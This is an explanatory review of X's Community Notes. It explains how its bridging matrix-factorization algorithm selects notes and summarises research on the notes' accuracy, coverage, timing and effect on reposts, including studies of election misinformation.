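# What the evidence on X's Community Notes says about bridging algorithms

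## How Community Notes decides which notes to show

Community Notes is a feature of X, formerly Twitter, that lets users attach short corrections or missing background to other people's posts. Users who enrol, called contributors, write the notes and rate one another's. An algorithm, not X's staff, decides which notes to show publicly. X says a note is shown "if enough contributors from different points of view rate that note as helpful", so the algorithm does more than count votes. An algorithm that selects content approved by people who usually disagree is called a bridging algorithm.

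Community Notes is the largest test of bridging so far. The public data from June 2026 contained 212.9 million ratings of 2.33 million notes by 1.07 million raters, even after *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) excluded infrequent raters and notes with few ratings. Other companies have followed X. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, adopted the same open-source algorithm in 2025, according to *The trust-consensus paradox* (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025), an analysis for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation.

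### From Birdwatch to Community Notes

Twitter started the programme on 25 January 2021 as a small pilot in the United States, under the name Birdwatch. Keith Coleman, who runs the product, remembers 500 participants on the first day and between 1,000 and 10,000 for a long time after that. He and three colleagues described the programme's history in *The Making of Community Notes*, a November 2024 interview with the magazine *Asterisk*. At first the notes appeared only on a separate site, not on the posts themselves, because the team did not know whether the contributions would be any good.

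The pilot used a supermajority rule. A note counted as helpful if at least 84% of its raters called it helpful, and as not helpful if 29% or fewer did. This rule was weak because a camp that was larger or more active than its opponents could supply the 84% by itself. Twitter's data and code were also public, so a group that wanted to push a note through could work out how many votes it needed.

On 28 February 2022 Twitter replaced the supermajority rule with a bridging algorithm. It used a banner in the rating interface to tell contributors that majority rule would no longer settle a note's status (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026, *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*). For some months only about a fifth of the American audience could see the notes the algorithm selected. Twitter opened them to all users in the United States in October 2022, renamed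 the programme Community Notes in November, and began showing notes worldwide on 11 December, making 2023 the first full year of global use.

### The path of a single note

To join Community Notes, a person needs an X account at least six months old, a verified phone number and a clean record under X's rules. New contributors start by rating other people's notes, and they earn points when their ratings match a note's eventual status. They can write notes only after reaching a score of five, as Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*. Ordinary users can request a note on a post, and if enough do, X alerts the contributors with the best records. Since late 2025 some of the writers have been AI accounts, but their notes go to the same human raters, according to the R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*.

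The contributor writes a few sentences, links to a source that dates the video, and submits the note without a public name. At first, only other contributors can see it. They mark it "Helpful", "Somewhat Helpful" or "Not Helpful" and may tick reasons for their rating. In the pilot, most contributors came across notes while reading Twitter as usual rather than through the list of notes that needed ratings, so those who rated a note tended to already follow the post's author or someone likely to share the post. The algorithm then uses the ratings to give the note a status of "Helpful", "Not Helpful" or "Needs More Ratings". The note appears publicly under the post only if its status is "Helpful".

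Ratings keep arriving after publication and the algorithm keeps updating the note's status, so a published note can disappear again, as Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) describe in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*.

### The 2022 algorithm

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out the method that Twitter had adopted. It rests on matrix factorization, a technique that film and shopping sites use for recommendations. The starting point is a huge table with a row for each rater and a column for each note. Nearly all of it is empty, since nobody rates more than a sliver of the notes. Matrix factorization explains the cells that do hold a rating by a few numbers fitted for each rater and each note, and the model here is short enough to write on one line:

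predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

The rating is 1 for "Helpful" and 0 for "Not Helpful"; X now codes "Somewhat Helpful" as 0.5. The terms on the right divide up the reasons why rater *u* might approve of note *n*:

- μ is the general tendency of ratings to be favourable.
- i_u is the leniency of the rater. Some people call nearly everything helpful.
- f_u and f_n are the factors of the rater and the note, their positions on a single axis of disagreement. If both lie on the same side of zero, the product is positive and the model predicts a better rating. If they lie on opposite sides, it predicts a worse one.
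- i_n is the note intercept, the helpfulness that remains once viewpoint and leniency have explained what they can. It decides publication.

The algorithm receives no information about contributors' party affiliations. It places them on the axis using only their ratings, so people who rated the same notes similarly are close together and people who rated them differently are far apart. A film site would use these positions to recommend films that suit each person's tastes. Wojcik and colleagues instead use them to discount approval that comes from like-minded people.

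To find the numbers, the computer searches for the values that make this sum as small as possible:

Σ (actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 (i_u² + i_n² + μ²) + 0.03 (f_u² + f_n²)

The first part is the prediction error. The rest penalizes large values for every rater and every note. Such penalties are common and keep a model from reading too much into sparse data. The bridging effect comes from weighting the penalty on intercepts five times as heavily as the penalty on factors, so the model attributes a note's support to its raters' viewpoints wherever it can. A note gets a high intercept only when viewpoint can't explain its support, which means that raters on both sides of the axis approved of it.

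A note with an intercept of at least 0.40 becomes "Helpful", and one at −0.08 or below becomes "Not Helpful". Notes in between stay at "Needs More Ratings".

Wojcik and colleagues added several filters to this core model. The first removes notes with fewer than five ratings and raters with fewer than ten, because the early data were very thin, with a median of four ratings per note after 45 weeks. The model then runs once and gives each remaining note a provisional status. The next filter compares each person's early ratings with these provisional outcomes and drops all of that person's ratings if fewer than 66% match. It counts only ratings that were among a note's first five and made within 48 hours of the note's creation, so that nobody can score well by copying a known result. Contributors who have also written notes are judged on how those notes fared as well. Together, the checks on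 people removed about half of the raters and half of the ratings. The model then runs again on the remaining data to set each note's final status.

The filter on raters is meant to keep careless and malicious people from influencing the result. But it measures a rater's quality by agreement with the outcome, so it can't distinguish a careful rater who is often in the minority from a careless one.

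Wojcik and colleagues say they would rather miss good notes than show bad ones (precision over recall), since a bad note under a widely read post would harm the community and the company's reputation. They used only one axis because a second barely improved the predictions (the typical error on ratings held back from the fit fell from 0.076 to 0.073) and made the results harder to interpret and reproduce. They expected to add axes as the contributor base grew.

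### A worked example

A simplified example shows the effect of the unequal penalties. In this example, μ is 0.2, all raters are equally lenient, and each rater is at either +1 or −1 on the axis.

Note A has ten ratings, all from raters at +1, and nine of the ten are "Helpful". Under the supermajority rule it passes comfortably, with 90%. The bridging model has to reproduce an average rating of 0.9. It gets 0.2 from μ, so the other two terms must supply the remaining 0.7:

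i_n + f_n = 0.7

Any split of the 0.7 between the intercept and the factor predicts the ratings equally well, so the algorithm chooses the split with the smallest penalty. The penalty would be 0.15 × 0.49, or about 0.074, if the intercept made up the whole 0.7, and about 0.015 if the factor did. It is smallest when the factor is five times the intercept, which puts f_n at about 0.58 and i_n at about 0.12. Because i_n is far below 0.40, the algorithm withholds the note.

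More votes from the same side would not get Note A shown. Even if a thousand raters at +1 all called it helpful, its intercept would rise to only about 0.13.

Note B also has nine "Helpful" ratings out of ten, but five of its raters sit at +1 and five, including the one dissenter, at −1. The average rating is then 1.0 on the +1 side and 0.8 on the −1 side, and fitting these averages requires i_n + f_n = 0.8 and i_n − f_n = 0.6. The model can't attribute the support to a large factor, because a factor that raises the prediction on one side lowers it on the other. It therefore gives the note an intercept of about 0.7 and a factor of about 0.1, and the algorithm publishes the note.

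The two notes have the same number of votes and the same share of approval. A simple count cannot tell them apart.

The example also shows that a few raters can greatly affect a note's score. Suppose Note A receives an eleventh rating, from someone at −1. If that person finds the note helpful, the intercept rises to about 0.72, well above the threshold. If not, the intercept is only about 0.24. Real raters are spread along the axis and their positions are estimates, so one rating seldom changes an actual note's score this much. Still, a note with few ratings from one side has an unstable score, and some of X's later additions address this.

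### What X has added since

The deployed system is now much larger than the 2022 model, but the equation is still central to it. X runs further versions of the model for particular topics and groups of raters, and a newer "Gaussian" method of combining ratings. Andreou and Sirivianos examined the open-source pipeline and found that all of these still represent a viewpoint by a single factor. A note must also have a factor between −0.5 and 0.5 (Note A, at 0.58, would fail this test too) and a minimum surplus of helpful over unhelpful ratings.

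Other rules use the reasons that raters tick. If a note gets an unexpected number of "Incorrect" marks from raters whom the model would not expect to give them, it has to clear a higher threshold, according to documentation that X published in March 2025. Under the same guide, every note that qualifies waits at least 30 minutes for more ratings, and up to 180 minutes if a separate statistical model predicts that it will soon lose its status. X stresses that this second model can only delay a note, and that matrix factorization always sets the final status. Delay has a drawback, since posts spread fast. A comment filed with the Oversight Board (2025), the body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, links complaints about slowness to a new scoring method that X began to pilot in November 2025.

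### Three views of the method

By 2019, Coleman says, many people did not want a technology or media company to decide what was misleading, and a label that readers think is biased is unlikely to inform them. The designers meant to solve this by requiring agreement across viewpoints, which they argue would also select for accuracy. Jay Baxter, the engineer who led the work on the algorithm, reasons that people who have disagreed substantially in the past tend to agree that a note is helpful only when it is also very accurate. He says bridging works almost better on divisive subjects than on uncontroversial ones, because hostile readers are less forgiving, and a note with a poor source or a slanted phrase loses one side's support. Baxter and colleagues accept that some posts will never get a note this way. But Coleman questions whether there is a point in displaying a correct note that is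 not going to inform anyone. Such a note may even do damage if readers who find it unfair come to distrust other notes. As evidence that the selected notes do inform people of both parties, the designers cite Twitter's surveys and an experiment on the live platform.

Critics reply that consensus is not the same as accuracy. People on both sides may like a note that is wrong, and Wojcik and colleagues themselves conceded that nothing guarantees a minimum standard of accuracy. The critics worry more that one side will reject a note that is right. Paul Bouchaud and Pedro Ramaciotti, who study political opinion on social networks, make this point in *Algorithmic resolution of crowd-sourced moderation on X in polarized settings across countries* (2025). They find that the algorithm identifies the main political divide in each country well, and they conclude that the system "fails by design to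 moderate the most polarizing content". In their view, the system is working as designed. The more sharply a subject splits the raters, the more of a note's support the model attributes to viewpoint, and the lower the note's intercept. They repeated the charge in the title of the version published in *Science Advances*, *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (2026).

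ISD's analysts call the problem a paradox of consensus. A system that depends on users' agreement needs their trust, and it earns that trust partly by not showing notes they disagree about, but some of the most harmful falsehoods concern subjects that divide them. The analysts cite the claim of fraud in the 2020 American presidential election, where raters strongly opposed corrections despite clear evidence. De la Fuente and colleagues suspect that confidence in the whole programme might fall if X published more such notes.

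That last point is close to what Coleman says, and the two sides agree on more of the mechanism than their language suggests. Wojcik and colleagues had already warned in 2022 that a bridging algorithm might, in an extreme case, become good only at finding notes on trivial topics. The two sides still disagree about whether an accurate note that one camp rejects would do some good. The designers think mostly of readers who have made up their minds and will resent the correction, while critics also consider undecided readers, who see a false post with no note under it.

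A third group accepts bridging but criticizes the model that implements it. Andreou and Sirivianos consider two raters who share a political position but differ in how much they trust public health agencies, official statistics or the mainstream press. If both rate a note helpful, it has bridged a real disagreement, but a model with one axis places them at the same point and doesn't count their agreement as bridging. They therefore want a model that can represent more than one kind of disagreement. Wojcik and colleagues originally used a single axis because they were worried about overfitting about 124,000 ratings. X now has well over a thousand times as many, so that reason has weakened.

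Alimohammadi and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Andreou and Sirivianos, argue that moderation by consensus pressures minority raters to vote with the majority. They would weight raters by how reliable they have proved to be, not by how often they agree with others. Their criticism applies to the 66% filter and to the points that newcomers must earn, since both reward raters for matching the outcome. However, their proposal would require someone to establish which raters were right by a standard other than the raters' own agreement. X's design avoids this requirement, and the system was built because people distrusted any such authority.

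Evidence can settle much of this because X publishes the notes, the ratings and the code. The designers' case depends on how good the notes shown on posts are, and on whether bridging picks better ones than a vote would. The critics' case depends on how many misleading posts get no note, or get one too late to matter. The open question for the reformers is whose disagreement the algorithm bridges, since it can represent only one kind.

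## Whether bridging picks better notes than a vote, and how accurate they are

### Twitter's surveys of readers

Twitter tested the new rule on ordinary users before adopting it. Wojcik and colleagues sampled Twitter users who were not already enrolled in the programme and showed each person a tweet that a contributor had flagged as misleading. One group saw the tweet alone and another saw it with a note, and both then said whether they agreed with a one-sentence summary of the tweet's main claim. A separate group saw the tweet with its note and rated how helpful the note was.

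The December 2021 survey, known as Wave 2, had 7,387 respondents and used 38 notes, each scoring well on at least one of several candidate rules. People who saw a note chosen by the supermajority rule were 22% less likely to agree with the tweet's claim than people who saw no note. Those who saw a note chosen by matrix factorization were 41% less likely to agree. Readers also found the matrix factorization notes more helpful, by about three percentage points among Democrats and ten among Republicans.

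That gap is large, but it rests on fairly few responses. The models of agreement used 4,027 responses about supermajority notes and only 1,081 about bridging notes. There were only 4,512 responses in total, so at least 596 of the 1,081 were about notes that both rules chose. Bridging seems to have picked a smaller set of notes, many of which had also won the vote. The survey therefore can't separate the effect of bridging from the effect of choosing fewer notes, and a vote with a higher threshold might also have beaten 22%.

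The two sets of notes were also attached to partly different tweets. In the simplest models that Wojcik and colleagues report, which don't weight respondents, an estimated 32% of people who saw no note agreed with the tweets in the bridging set, against 23% in the supermajority set. Among people who saw a note, the figures were 21% and 20%. So the bridging notes brought agreement down from a higher starting point to about the same level. They may have been better notes that dealt with more believable falsehoods, or there may just have been more agreement to remove.

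The result on helpfulness matters most for the designers' argument. In Wave 2, 47% of Republicans called the bridging notes at least somewhat helpful, against 35% for supermajority notes, but the 47% has a margin of error of 12 points. A later survey, with a margin of about five points, gives that figure some support, as 48% of Republicans found its bridging notes helpful.

That later survey, Wave 3, took place in April 2022 with 15,935 respondents and 46 new notes. Twitter had settled on its algorithm by then, and seeing a note reduced agreement with the tweet by about 26%, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. Some drop from 41% was to be expected, because when researchers try several rules and keep the one that scores best, part of its score is usually luck that doesn't carry over to new data. Wave 3 also included notes with an intercept of 0.3, below the 0.40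 needed for publication, which may have weakened the effect. The survey supports the claim that bridging notes change what readers of both parties believe, but it didn't test whether they do so better than notes chosen by vote.

### Persuasive is not the same as true

Wojcik and colleagues counted a note as informative if people who saw it agreed less with the tweet. A persuasive but false note would also count as informative. The surveys cannot show how often bridging selects a false note, because the researchers removed three notes with factual errors before each wave to avoid misinforming respondents. They also left out tweets that looked like harmful misinformation, where a correction would matter most.

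When Wave 3 respondents rated the accuracy of the whole tweet instead of their agreement with its main claim, seeing a note made no measurable difference. Wojcik and colleagues suspect that some people accept the correction but still feel that the tweet speaks to a larger truth. They conclude that accuracy ratings are a poor measure of what people have learned. They may well be right, but this also means that the headline figures describe a fairly narrow change of mind.

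Twitter's experiment on the live platform measured behaviour instead of opinions. From late July to late September 2022, the company made a fifth of American users eligible to see published notes and compared them with users who saw the same tweets without notes. People who could see the notes were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the tweet. About 2.4 million users in the test group looked at a tweet with a note, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Wojcik and colleagues think that errors in tracking who had seen a note made the effect look smaller than it was. But the experiment offers no evidence that bridging picks better notes than a vote, because no user saw notes chosen by a vote.

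All eight researchers worked at Twitter and were testing their employer's product. To their credit, their figures are detailed enough for outsiders to find the weaknesses described above. Still, the only direct comparison of the two rules on readers is a company survey of 38 notes, which the company also used to choose between them.

### Contributors before and after the change

Bertani and colleagues looked for effects on contributors. They compared 8,805 English-language notes from the eight months before the rule change and the seven months after it, fitting the same matrix factorization model to both periods. Raters and notes had formed two fairly distinct camps on the axis, but the camps gradually became less distinct after March 2022.

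They then built a network of who had rated whom, keeping only pairs of contributors with a clearly favourable or unfavourable relationship. They measured how neatly the network splits into two camps whose members approve of each other and disapprove of the other side. This measure, called alignment, is 0 when the split is no neater than chance would produce and 1 when it is perfect. Alignment fell from 0.740 to 0.649, while the share of unfavourable relationships rose from 0.320 to 0.390, so contributors disagreed more often, but their disagreements followed the split between the camps less closely.

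New contributors do not explain the pattern. When Bertani and colleagues restricted the later network to people who had been present earlier, alignment fell further, to 0.620, and the negative share rose to 0.446. They suggest that the points system encouraged negative ratings because spotting an obvious flaw in a note takes less work than checking that its sources support it, and both can earn a rater credit.

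Contributors knew about the new rule, so it may have changed how they rated. The study design can't establish this because Twitter did not assign some contributors to the old rule and others to the new one. The number of raters also roughly doubled between the two periods, from 6,155 to 12,813, and the news people were arguing about changed.

To see whether notes had improved, the researchers took 80 notes at random from each period and had ten people from an online panel judge each one. A note's score was the percentage who found it helpful minus the percentage who did not. The average score rose from 15.5 to 28.8, but the notes varied so much that the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.155, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 15 times in 100). Even a clear rise would have been weak evidence that bridging selects better notes, because the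 160 notes were drawn from everything contributors had written, published or not, and so measure the quality of the writing rather than of either rule's choices.

### Accuracy against the judgement of experts

Reader surveys can't establish whether notes are true, so other researchers have compared the notes with professionals' work. *Crowdsourced Fact-Checking at Twitter* (Saeed, Traub and colleagues, 2022) used all notes written up to September 2021, before bridging, whether or not they had been rated helpful. Paid online workers matched 2,208 of the annotated tweets to claims that professional fact-checkers had already judged. The professionals had reached a clear verdict for 1,793 of these tweets. Contributors reached the same verdict on 1,492 (83%) and the opposite one on 232. Their notes were evenly split on the other 69.

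The 83% agreement rate is less impressive given that the fact-checkers had rated 1,593 of the 1,793 claims as not credible. A contributor who called every tweet misleading would have agreed with them 89% of the time. On the 200 claims that the fact-checkers found credible or mostly credible, the contributors agreed in only 16 cases. The study therefore shows that contributors recognise false claims, but very little about whether they avoid calling true ones misleading.

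In some of the apparent mistakes, the note and the fact-check were both right. For example, President Biden joked that he came to the Senate 120 years ago. The fact-checkers rated the quotation credible because he did say it, while the note called a tweet misleading for taking the joke seriously. The matching of tweets to fact-checks was also loose. When Saeed and colleagues examined the 500 tweets most similar to a professional fact-check, they found a true match for only 75, yet the paid workers found one for 2,208 of 5,322. Many of the pairs probably concerned different claims, so the 83% is hard to interpret in either direction.

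Saeed and colleagues also applied the supermajority rule's 84% threshold, which left 533 tweets. The notes matched the fact-checkers' verdict on 333 of these (62%), compared with 68% of all 2,208 tweets. Both figures are low because they include tweets on which the fact-checkers reached no clear verdict. Notes that won the vote were therefore no more likely to agree with the fact-checkers than notes overall. This fits the designers' complaint about the old rule, but there is no comparable figure for bridging.

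A much higher figure comes from a study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines, which John Ayers and colleagues published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2024. According to UC San Diego's *Study Finds X’s (Formerly Twitter’s) Community Notes Provide Accurate, Credible Answers*, they searched 45,783 notes from December 2022 to December 2023 and found 657 on the vaccines. A team including an infectious-disease physician and a virologist judged a random sample of 205, as described in CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*. They found 97.5% entirely accurate, 2% partly accurate and one note (0.5%) inaccurate. The judges agreed on the accuracy of 96% of the notes before discussing their differences. Nearly half of the notes cited highly credible sources such as peer-reviewed research, and only 7% relied on weak ones such as blogs or tabloids.

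This is good evidence that bridging rarely publishes false notes about vaccines. Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo (2025), in *Community Notes*, treat the sampled notes as having reached the status "Helpful", and the university's account likewise describes notes attached to posts with about a million views on average. But contributors can link to a large research literature on vaccine safety, and the notes were mostly responses to what one of the researchers called "obvious misinformation". Notes on a war that has just begun, or on what a candidate meant by a remark, may be less accurate.

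Pilarski and colleagues (2024) compared Community Notes with "snoping", replying to a post with a link to a fact-check. Mohammadi and colleagues, who reviewed the research on the programme, report that the two rarely covered the same post but usually reached the same verdict when they did. This agreement is reassuring only for posts that attracted both kinds of correction, which may well be the easy ones to judge. The vaccine study and Saeed and colleagues' data also predate AI note writers.

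Even if every published note were accurate, the algorithm could still be withholding many other accurate notes. Suppose contributors propose 1,000 notes and the algorithm publishes 100, of which 97 are accurate. If only ten of the withheld notes are accurate, readers see about nine in ten of all the accurate notes. If 600 are, readers see about one in seven. Published notes are 97% accurate in both cases, and an algorithm can often raise that rate by publishing less. The vaccine study suggests that the designers succeeded in keeping out bad notes on that subject, but it doesn't address the critics' complaint about good notes that never appear.

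### How much notes depend on fact-checkers

When Meta adopted community notes, it ended its partnership with professional fact-checkers in the United States. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the fact-checkers had been "too politically biased" and had destroyed more trust than they created. But some contributors' notes rely on the work of professional fact-checkers, so the professionals may still be needed even if contributors can do the same job.

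Borenstein and colleagues (2025) found that at least 5% of English-language notes link to a professional fact-check. Stewart and colleagues report that the share in that study rises to 7% among published notes, and Mohammadi and colleagues add that it is higher on sensitive topics. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found such links in 3.5% of proposed notes up to March 2025. Stewart and colleagues themselves found them in 21,530 of 671,358 notes (3.2%) from September 2024 to June 2025.

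These counts differ partly because the researchers counted different things. Borenstein and colleagues looked only at notes in English, while the other two counts cover all languages, and 11.2% of Italian notes cite a fact-checker, compared with 1.7% of Japanese ones. Language can't explain the whole difference, because Stewart and colleagues got 3.2% for English as well. The researchers also defined fact-checkers differently. Stewart and colleagues counted only organisations certified by the International Fact-Checking Network, whereas Bouchaud and Ramaciotti added those in a Duke University directory. Solovev and Pröllochs (2025), in *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks*, found 3.34%, but that is a share of links rather than notes, and one note may contain several links.

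Notes that cite fact-checkers are also published more often. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 21.3% of such notes in the United States were published, well above the average for American notes. The rate was 27% when the note's writer leaned right and 18% when the writer leaned left. Stewart and colleagues found a smaller advantage across all languages, 12.7% against 8.1% for notes without such a link. Stewart and colleagues' rates are probably lower because they kept every note, while Bouchaud and Ramaciotti dropped notes arguing that a post needed no correction and notes with fewer than five ratings, which can't be published.

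Citing a fact-check may not be what causes the better result. Professional fact-checkers tend to check claims they can settle, and a contributor who looks up a fact-check may be more careful in other ways. In Italian, where contributors cite fact-checkers most, notes that did so fared slightly worse than other notes (6.9% against 8.0%).

On these figures, the great majority of notes don't link directly to a fact-checker. News outlets are cited far more often, in at least a quarter of notes. However, counting links misses contributors who read a fact-check and then cite the original document. It also misses the benefit contributors get when fact-checkers have already examined a claim. In most of Saeed and colleagues' matched cases, the professionals had debunked the claim before anyone posted the tweet. Contributors were faster than the professionals in 129 of the 2,208 cases, and in those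 they were about ten times faster on average. They can therefore work alone, but much of their work consisted of applying existing knowledge to a new post.

That makes it risky to treat notes as a reason to stop paying for fact-checks. Stewart and colleagues note that only 26.7% of the certified organisations received no money from Meta, and that 30% expected to produce less once the partnership ended. Contributors would then have fewer fact-checks to cite, especially in languages with only one certified organisation.

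### Whether people trust notes more

Zuckerberg's argument was more about trust than accuracy, and notes do have an advantage in trust over the labels that platforms used before. Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024), in *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, showed 36 posts to 1,810 Americans. Some participants saw misleading posts with a simple warning label, attributed either to experts or to other users, while others saw them with a community note that explained what was wrong. People on both sides of politics trusted the notes more than the labels.

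Most of the difference came from the explanation rather than a general preference for other users over experts. The experiment compared a few sentences of reasoning with a bare label, so it doesn't show that people would trust the same sentences less if a professional had written them. *Trust the crowd*, a 2026 study, found that crowdsourced and expert fact-checks reduced people's confidence in misinformation about equally. A platform that wanted to keep its fact-checkers could probably regain some trust by printing their reasons under the post.

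## How many notes appear on X and Meta, how soon, and with what effect

Most notes never appear. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti studied notes that called a post misleading, using data up to March 2025. The algorithm had published 11.97% of them and rejected 2.81%, and the other 85.22% were still at "Needs More Ratings". Notes go unpublished mainly because they never get a verdict, and raters rarely agree that a note is bad.

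Other counts are similar. *Collaboratively Adding Context to Social Media Posts Reduces the Sharing of False News* (Renault, Restrepo-Amariles and Troussel-Clément, 2024) found that 11.3% of 286,198 notes written up to December 2023 had reached "Helpful" status. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025) found a rate of 11.5% among about 1.8 million notes.

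Notes about elections do worse than notes overall. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used keywords to find notes about four elections and compared them with all notes from a month before each vote to a week after it.

| Election | Election notes published | All notes published |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

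The American rate was less than half the general rate, and the other three were about a quarter below it. By contrast, the algorithm published 39% of notes about scams, fraud and impersonation, which people of any party have reason to dislike. The critics predicted this pattern, but partisans may also write weaker notes during a campaign, and the comparison can't separate bad notes from good ones that one side rejected.

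### Counting false posts instead of notes

Not every unpublished note is a missed correction. Some notes are wrong. Columbia Journalism Review describes one that set off accusations of manipulation against the broadcaster MSNBC over a protest video, after a screenshot of the note spread before contributors had finished rating it. The video was what it appeared to be. Other notes are redundant, because several contributors often write about the same post. By March 2025, contributors had proposed more than 19,000 notes on about 3,300 of Elon Musk's posts. Many notes also get too few ratings for the algorithm to judge them, and about one in six had fewer than five.

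A post can have several proposed notes, so counting posts instead of notes avoids the redundancy. In data from late 2022 to mid-2024, Chuai and colleagues found 437,396 proposed notes on 233,908 posts. The algorithm published 43,782 of the notes (10.0%), and these appeared on 35,265 posts, about 15% of those with any proposed note. Requests from readers make little difference. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that a note eventually appeared on 17.1% of posts for which at least five users had requested one.

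But these figures still include posts that needed no correction, and they leave out false posts that nobody wrote a note about. To count missed corrections, researchers have to start with posts known to be false. Science Feedback's *Despite Community Notes, most content reviewed by fact-checkers in Europe goes unaddressed* did this with 894 posts that fact-checkers in 22 European countries had identified as misinformation. Only 11.7% carried a note or another warning label, 19.5% were no longer on the platform, and 68.8% showed no sign of action.

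The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, examined 283 misleading posts about the 2024 American election. According to VOA, 209 of them (74%) did not show an accurate note to all users, and those posts had 2.2 billion views. This count is the most relevant to the critics' complaint, because the CCDH says that notes for the 209 posts were available but X wasn't displaying them. The CCDH is one of X's most vocal opponents, though, and it judged the notes' accuracy itself. Engadget's *X's Community Notes feature has one job, and it's failing to do it* reports that X's Keith Coleman defended the quality and reach of the notes that do appear, saying that hundreds had appeared on thousands of posts in the previous month. In that reply, he didn't dispute that available notes weren't being displayed.

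The newest count concerns the American midterm elections of November 2026. NewsGuard, which rates the credibility of news sites, found no note on 93.1% of the X posts it had identified as spreading false claims about the vote. Thirteen posts did have one, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP. These figures imply a sample of 188 or 189 posts. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) reports that the posts spread 27 false claims and that, for 23 of those claims, none of the posts had a note. Musk, who owns X, had promoted at least four of the claims, and none of his posts promoting them had a note.

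It is unclear how NewsGuard chose the posts, because AFP's report gave no sample size, dates or method (EconoTimes, *X Accounted for 55% of Tracked Midterm False-Claim Appearances, NewsGuard Says*, 2026). Deletion may also distort the count. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that a third of posts with a published note had disappeared by the time they collected their data, compared with 15% of posts whose notes had not been published. A search of posts that are still online therefore misses some of the system's successes. Even so, correcting for deletion on that scale could not raise the 7% to anything near half.

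The three organisations chose their posts in different ways, so averaging their results would mean little. But all three found notes on only a minority of the posts they had already judged misleading.

### Published notes that disappear

Of the 43,782 published notes that Chuai and colleagues studied, 13,202 (30.2%) later lost their "Helpful" status and stopped appearing on their posts. That left 30,580 published notes, or 7.0% of all the notes proposed.

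Many more contributors see a note once it is published. The number of ratings jumped by 39.3% as soon as a note appeared. The jump was 89.5% for notes that later disappeared and 17.3% for those that stayed. Chuai and colleagues then grouped raters by how closely their past ratings had matched those of the note's writer. After publication, ratings from like-minded raters became more favourable and ratings from opposed raters became more negative. Both shifts were larger for notes that later disappeared.

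Only 7.9% of the ratings in the four hours before and after publication came from opposed raters, and most new ratings were positive. Extra support from one side barely raises the intercept, as with Note A in the worked example, but a few objections from the other side can lower it a lot, so the notes could still fall below the threshold.

To test this explanation, the researchers reran the algorithm without the opposed raters' ratings, and the scores of the vanished notes rose the most. Chuai and colleagues conclude that partisan or strategic rating removes notes more than poor quality does. The role of partisan or strategic rating is better supported than the claim that poor quality matters less. Taking out a note's critics will raise almost any note's score, and some of those critics, whose ratings a bridging algorithm is supposed to count, may have spotted a real error that the first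 raters missed.

Notes were more likely to disappear from posts about politics or health, and from posts by verified users and people with many followers. They also disappeared more often from posts by left-leaning authors than from posts by right-leaning authors. The data can't show whether biased raters, organised campaigns or weaker notes caused this. They also end before March 2025, when X published its description of the longer wait for notes that seem likely to lose their status. That rule should reduce disappearances, but it delays some notes.

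### How soon notes appear, and how far they slow a post

In early 2025, half of the notes that appeared did so within 15 hours and 17 minutes of the original post. The median time from a note's submission to its appearance was only 4 hours and 47 minutes, so much of the delay seems to come before a note is submitted. Notes were not noticeably faster than in 2023, for which Renault and colleagues found a median of 14.3 hours. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues report a much longer delay of 65.7 hours, but this is a mean, which a few very late notes can raise.

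Posts spread faster than that. Among posts whose notes stayed unpublished, Renault and colleagues found that half of all reposts came within five hours and 80% within 16. A typical note therefore appears after most of a post's reposts have happened.

Notes substantially reduce how much a post spreads after they appear. Renault and colleagues compared 575 English-language posts whose notes had scored just above the publication threshold with 711 whose notes had scored just below it. The posts were similar and had been spreading in the same way, but only the first group displayed a note. Once the notes appeared, reposts in that group fell by 49.1% relative to the other. A second method matched posts by their number of reposts up to the moment of publication. After that moment, posts with notes collected an average of 594 further reposts, compared with the 1,250 expected from their matches.

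Two other teams got comparable results. *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) found that reposts fell by 46.1% after a note was attached. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2026) found a fall of 61.2%, based on 237,180 posts with more than 431 million reposts in total. Much of the difference comes from timing. Slaughter and colleagues studied March to June 2023, and Chuai and colleagues' estimates for those four months range from 45.6% to 55.2%, according to the journal version of the Slaughter paper, *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*. All of these effects are larger than the 25–34% in Twitter's own 2022 experiment.

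The effect is much smaller over a post's whole life. Renault and colleagues estimate that notes cut total reposts by about 16%, and Slaughter and colleagues, in their March 2026 revision, estimate 11.6%. EconoTimes reports a 14.9% reduction in total engagement from the study of 237,180 posts.

One study seems to contradict these findings. In *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?*, Chuai, Tian and colleagues (2024) compared posts from before and after the American and worldwide launches in late 2022. They found no evidence that the launches reduced reposts or likes of misleading posts, and they suspected that the notes came too late.

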